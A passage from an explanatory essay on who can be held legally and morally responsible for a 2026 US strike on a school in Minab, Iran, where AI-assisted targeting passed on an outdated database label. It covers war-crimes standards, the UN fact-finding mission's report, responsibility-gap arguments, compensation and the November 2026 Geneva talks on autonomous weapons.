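| State | State responsibility | Its forces broke an international rule | Few courts can hear the case |
| Commander who approved the strike | War crime, or neglect of duty under military law | For a war crime, intent or, before some courts, recklessness | The commander may have believed the label |
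| Superior officer | Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | There may be no underlying crime |
| Operator who fired | War crime | The operator knew that the target was civilian | The operator may have seen only coordinates |
| Data analyst | Discipline, or neglect of duty | The analyst neglected a defined task | The analyst may have had no say in the strike |
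| Developer | Product liability, or complicity in a crime | A defect caused the harm, or the developer knowingly helped a crime | The software may have worked as specified |

The case against a state is the easiest to prove because it doesn't require identifying a guilty individual. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. Failing to verify a target breaks the rules even if nobody meant any harm. But if the forces took every feasible precaution and still hit a school, there may be no breach and so no liability, which Crootof calls a legal loophole for accidents.

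War crimes are harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack *intentionally* against civilians or civilian objects. Someone who honestly believes that a school is a barracks doesn't intend to attack a school. This is true even if the belief is careless, because under the statute a mistake that removes the intent doesn't have to be reasonable. Crootof defends this high standard for criminal punishment but wants other remedies for accidents.

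Recklessness lies between an honest mistake and intent. A reckless commander knows about a risk and goes ahead anyway, while a careless one fails to notice it. Courts disagree on whether recklessness is enough to convict. The International Criminal Court's judges have read the Rome Statute's general rule as requiring near certainty about the result, which excludes recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence wasn't. The outcome of a charge over Minab could therefore depend on which law the court applied.

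Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem, although its "should have known" test is easier to meet. It holds commanders responsible for crimes by people under their control. A program can't commit a crime, so if none of those people had the necessary intent, the commander has no crime to answer for.

The Belgrade embassy bombing involved no AI, but it shows that bad data can leave nobody to prosecute. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the bomber's crew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that charging senior leaders would be inappropriate, because officials from another agency had given them the wrong information. That agency, the CIA, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

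A passage published by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) argues that Minab may not meet the Rome Statute's test, and that a lesser charge under Article 92 of the American military code is more realistic. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a legal duty existed and that the accused culpably neglected it. The charge would fit a case involving an outdated record if someone had a clear duty to update it. But the armed forces would have to charge their own members, and after Kunduz they chose administrative measures instead.

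### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published the most serious official accusation in September 2026. Its report (A/HRC/63/61) found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The experts considered the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use.

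The mission based this on the United States' failure to update the targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters story, reports that the mission considered these failures more than negligence. In the mission's view, the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly about that risk.

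An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, also attributes to the mission a claim that American intelligence had suggested a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The later version's account of Minab omits this claim and refers to the databases instead. A tip about a commander's whereabouts could explain a hurried strike, which a ten-year-old label can't, but the claim is weak evidence because Reuters dropped it.

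The mission's evidence was also limited. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, videos, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Much of this concerned Iran's own crackdown on protesters, which the mission judged to involve crimes against humanity. Iran didn't let the investigators in, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Washington didn't answer their three letters. The investigators could establish from outside that the building was a school, but it is much harder to establish what American officers knew without those officers' records.

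"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The mission can't bring charges, but prosecutors elsewhere can use its findings. The International Criminal Court would normally have no jurisdiction, because neither country has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this case, or the UN Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto a referral.

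### The American reply and the lawyers' disagreement

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump had said in June that nobody hit the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it does not rebut the mission's allegation of recklessness.

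Shalev also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that the military's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. This is close to admitting that the United States fired the missile, but it is not an admission that anyone broke the law.

The mission's claim that "the US" was aware of the risk is open to challenge. A state can be aware of something because one of its analysts wrote it down, but a criminal court needs one person who had both the knowledge and a guilty part in the attack. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 didn't order the strike, and the commanders who did may never have read the analyst's note.

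The warnings on old Iranian records are better evidence against the commanders, if CNN's sources are right that they approved targets despite those warnings. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the warnings were. Suppose 300 approved targets carried the same warning and one in 100 of them had become civilian. A commander might be able to defend approving any one of them by arguing that a 1% risk isn't substantial. But approving all 300 unchecked would make the chance of at least one wrong strike 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Criminal law usually treats each attack separately, so it tends to miss the decision to approve them all.

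The design of the software could also affect a commander's guilt. If Maven displayed the warning beside this record, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the risk. If Maven left the warning out, the commander has a better defence, although the state was just as badly informed.

The second difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which Article 51 of the Protocol applies to several kinds of attack, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles hit a specific building, which planners apparently took for a military one. The mission seems to have reasoned that an attack on a building whose use nobody has confirmed isn't directed at a military objective. A defence lawyer would reply that the planners aimed at a specific target but misidentified it.

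Lawyers outside the mission mostly agree that the strike broke the duty to take precautions, but disagree on whether it was a crime. In March Human Rights Watch (2026) called it a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International's conclusion depends on what the planners knew. Amnesty official Erika Guevara-Rosas, quoted by Common Dreams, said an intelligence failure would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of humanitarian law. If the United States knew that a school stood next to the base and still attacked without taking feasible precautions, such as striking at night, Amnesty International (2026) would want the strike investigated as a war crime.

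Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk. An article in Lawfare agrees that sufficiently reckless conduct may be criminal, and calls for investigators to examine whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff contributed.

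Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who said in a Sky documentary that target records had gone years without review, although internal rules required a new check every three to five years. He also said that analysts routinely warned their seniors and that leaders considered the state of the database acceptable. If this one former employee's allegation is accurate, it strengthens the case that the military should have known, which matters most for the state's responsibility. It doesn't show what the approving commander knew about this building.

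There is good public evidence that the duty to verify was breached. The building was a fixed target, its playground had been visible for years, and some records carried warnings. A war-crimes conviction would need more evidence, probably the logs of what particular officers saw and any reasons they gave for going ahead.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI creates a deeper problem than missing evidence. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what it does.

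Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for a fully autonomous weapon:

- The programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon could err, and doesn't control what it later learns.
- The commander sends the weapon out but doesn't choose its targets, so blaming the commander becomes less fair the more autonomous it is.
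- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

If responsibility requires control over the particular act, nobody is responsible for some errors. But a commander who orders an artillery barrage can't predict where each shell will land, and is still responsible for firing shells with a known spread into a town. Similarly, a commander who deploys a weapon with a known error rate can be responsible for taking that risk. This argument is weaker if nobody could have measured the error rate, although using a weapon without knowing how often it fails may itself be reckless.

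Neither argument fits a case where AI only passed on bad data. In the public accounts of Minab, people gave the building its military label, and nobody has shown that a model did anything surprising with it. A competent official could have predicted that a program importing a database would also import its old entries. Even if Maven had ranked the school highly for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the gap in responsibility would cover only the ranking, not the label.

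Responsibility for Minab is hard to assign because many people each contributed a little, which political theorists call the problem of "many hands". AI can make this worse. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that it becomes harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it, and that a faster pace may gradually change what counts as a "reasonable" mistake. The second point is more worrying, because if every commander approves a target in a minute, a court that asks what a reasonable commander would have done may accept a minute as normal.

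### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases are civilian and include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

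Suppose a reviewer has 86 seconds to approve a target whose record looks current but is ten years old. The reviewer gives the final approval and so is the easiest person to blame, but had little chance of finding the mistake. Disciplining only the reviewer would not correct the database, slow the pace of approvals or hold the commander who set that pace accountable.

Elish warns about misplaced blame, but her idea doesn't excuse every operator. The brigade staff who struck the World Central Kitchen cars had time to identify the second and third vehicles again, and their own procedure required it. A useful test is whether the operator had the information, time and authority to act differently.

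People can also blame the machine, as happened after Minab. Crootof argues that blaming AI would be a mistake even if it did play a role, because the flawed decision-making process is the Pentagon's. Blaming AI can protect senior officials just as well as blaming the operator.

### Three replies to the gap

Responsibility can be shared among the analyst, the commander, the supplier and others, which describes Minab well. But under criminal law, the slight carelessness of ten people doesn't add up to a crime. Shared responsibility is more useful for deciding who must change how they work, apologise or lose their post.

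In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could voluntarily accept the blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Under a similar arrangement for targeting data, an officer would sign for the accuracy of a target list, and so would have a strong reason to ask how old the records were. The objection is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. The agreement could justify dismissing the officer, but hardly imprisoning them for an error they had no way to find.

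The third reply places responsibility on the state, which chose the software, set the pace and decided how many analysts to employ. It applies equally well whether AI introduced an error, passed it on or played no part, and victims don't need to know which. Its weakness is that taxpayers bear the cost, while the officials who reduced the checks on targeting data may lose nothing.

### Paying for mistakes

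The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The United States has often paid widely varying amounts after such accidents without accepting legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $249,000 each, while Iran was suing it at the International Court of Justice. After the Kunduz attack it paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

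**War torts.** In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes making such payments a duty. States would have to pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was unlawful. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money instead of punishment. Under her proposal, the families at Minab would not have to prove who knew about the old record or what Maven displayed.

Even under liability without fault, they would still have to prove which state fired. That is fairly clear at Minab, but not in every case. The mission also accused the United States of a strike in the city of Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians, and Central Command says it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

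Larger compensation payments give states more financial reason to take care. Suppose that rechecking 1,000 fixed targets costs $2 million and prevents one strike that would kill ten people. The check would save the state $60,000 in compensation at the Kunduz rate, but about $2.5 million at the Flight 655 rate, which is more than the check costs. Governments have other reasons to avoid killing civilians, but a low fixed payment adds little incentive.

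Critics can object that such payments put a price on killing, or that a state might pay to avoid prosecuting anyone. A treaty could prevent the second problem by keeping criminal cases separate. The larger obstacle is that the states most likely to pay would have to agree to the regime.

**Supplier liability.** Companies can test their software better than foreign civilians can, so making them pay for defects might lead them to improve it. American law makes this difficult. Crootof notes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so others bear the cost of defects. In 1992, a federal appeals court rejected claims that relatives of those killed on Flight 655 had brought against the United States and the companies that built Aegis.

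Even without that protection, a supplier whose program passed on a government's old data could say that the program worked as designed, much as Palantir has done over Minab. A claim against the supplier would be stronger if the contract required the software to flag old records and it failed to. Victims might also struggle to work out which company to sue, because Maven combines software from several. Woodcock and Dorsey write that it now includes Grok, xAI's language model. Supplier liability therefore suits cases where a model makes a false detection better than errors like the one at Minab.

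Each target record could have a named owner, an office that must confirm what the site is used for and can remove it from the target list. This would create the clear duty that a charge of neglect needs, and analysts would know where to send doubts. But a junior analyst could be blamed for falling behind on more reviews than anyone could manage. Owners should therefore have to report how many records are overdue for review, and a commander who strikes an overdue target should take over responsibility for it in writing.

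A state would do well to adopt compensation, which helps the families, and named owners, who help prevent further mistakes. Neither measure replaces a criminal investigation when there is evidence that someone knew the risk.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main international talks on AI in weapons cover only part of this problem. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding.

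UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, as opponents have argued in earlier rounds, but it does not specify how much control a person must keep.

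Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity. According to Anews, the ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It also reminded states that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 of them had called for negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners described the result as the lowest common denominator.

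The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. A draft from their talks in May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on a weapon's targets and on where and for how long it operates. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for argument as "appropriate levels" of judgment does in the Pentagon's directive. The parties had agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. That principle rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible for an old record.

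An instrument of this kind would probably not cover AI decision-support systems, so even a full ban on autonomous weapons might not change how anyone checks a target database. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles flew to coordinates they had received. Supporters of stricter rules could argue that an approval given in seconds, on a machine's recommendation, isn't real human intervention. But a treaty would have to define how much review is enough, and the United States hasn't accepted such a definition even in its own directive.
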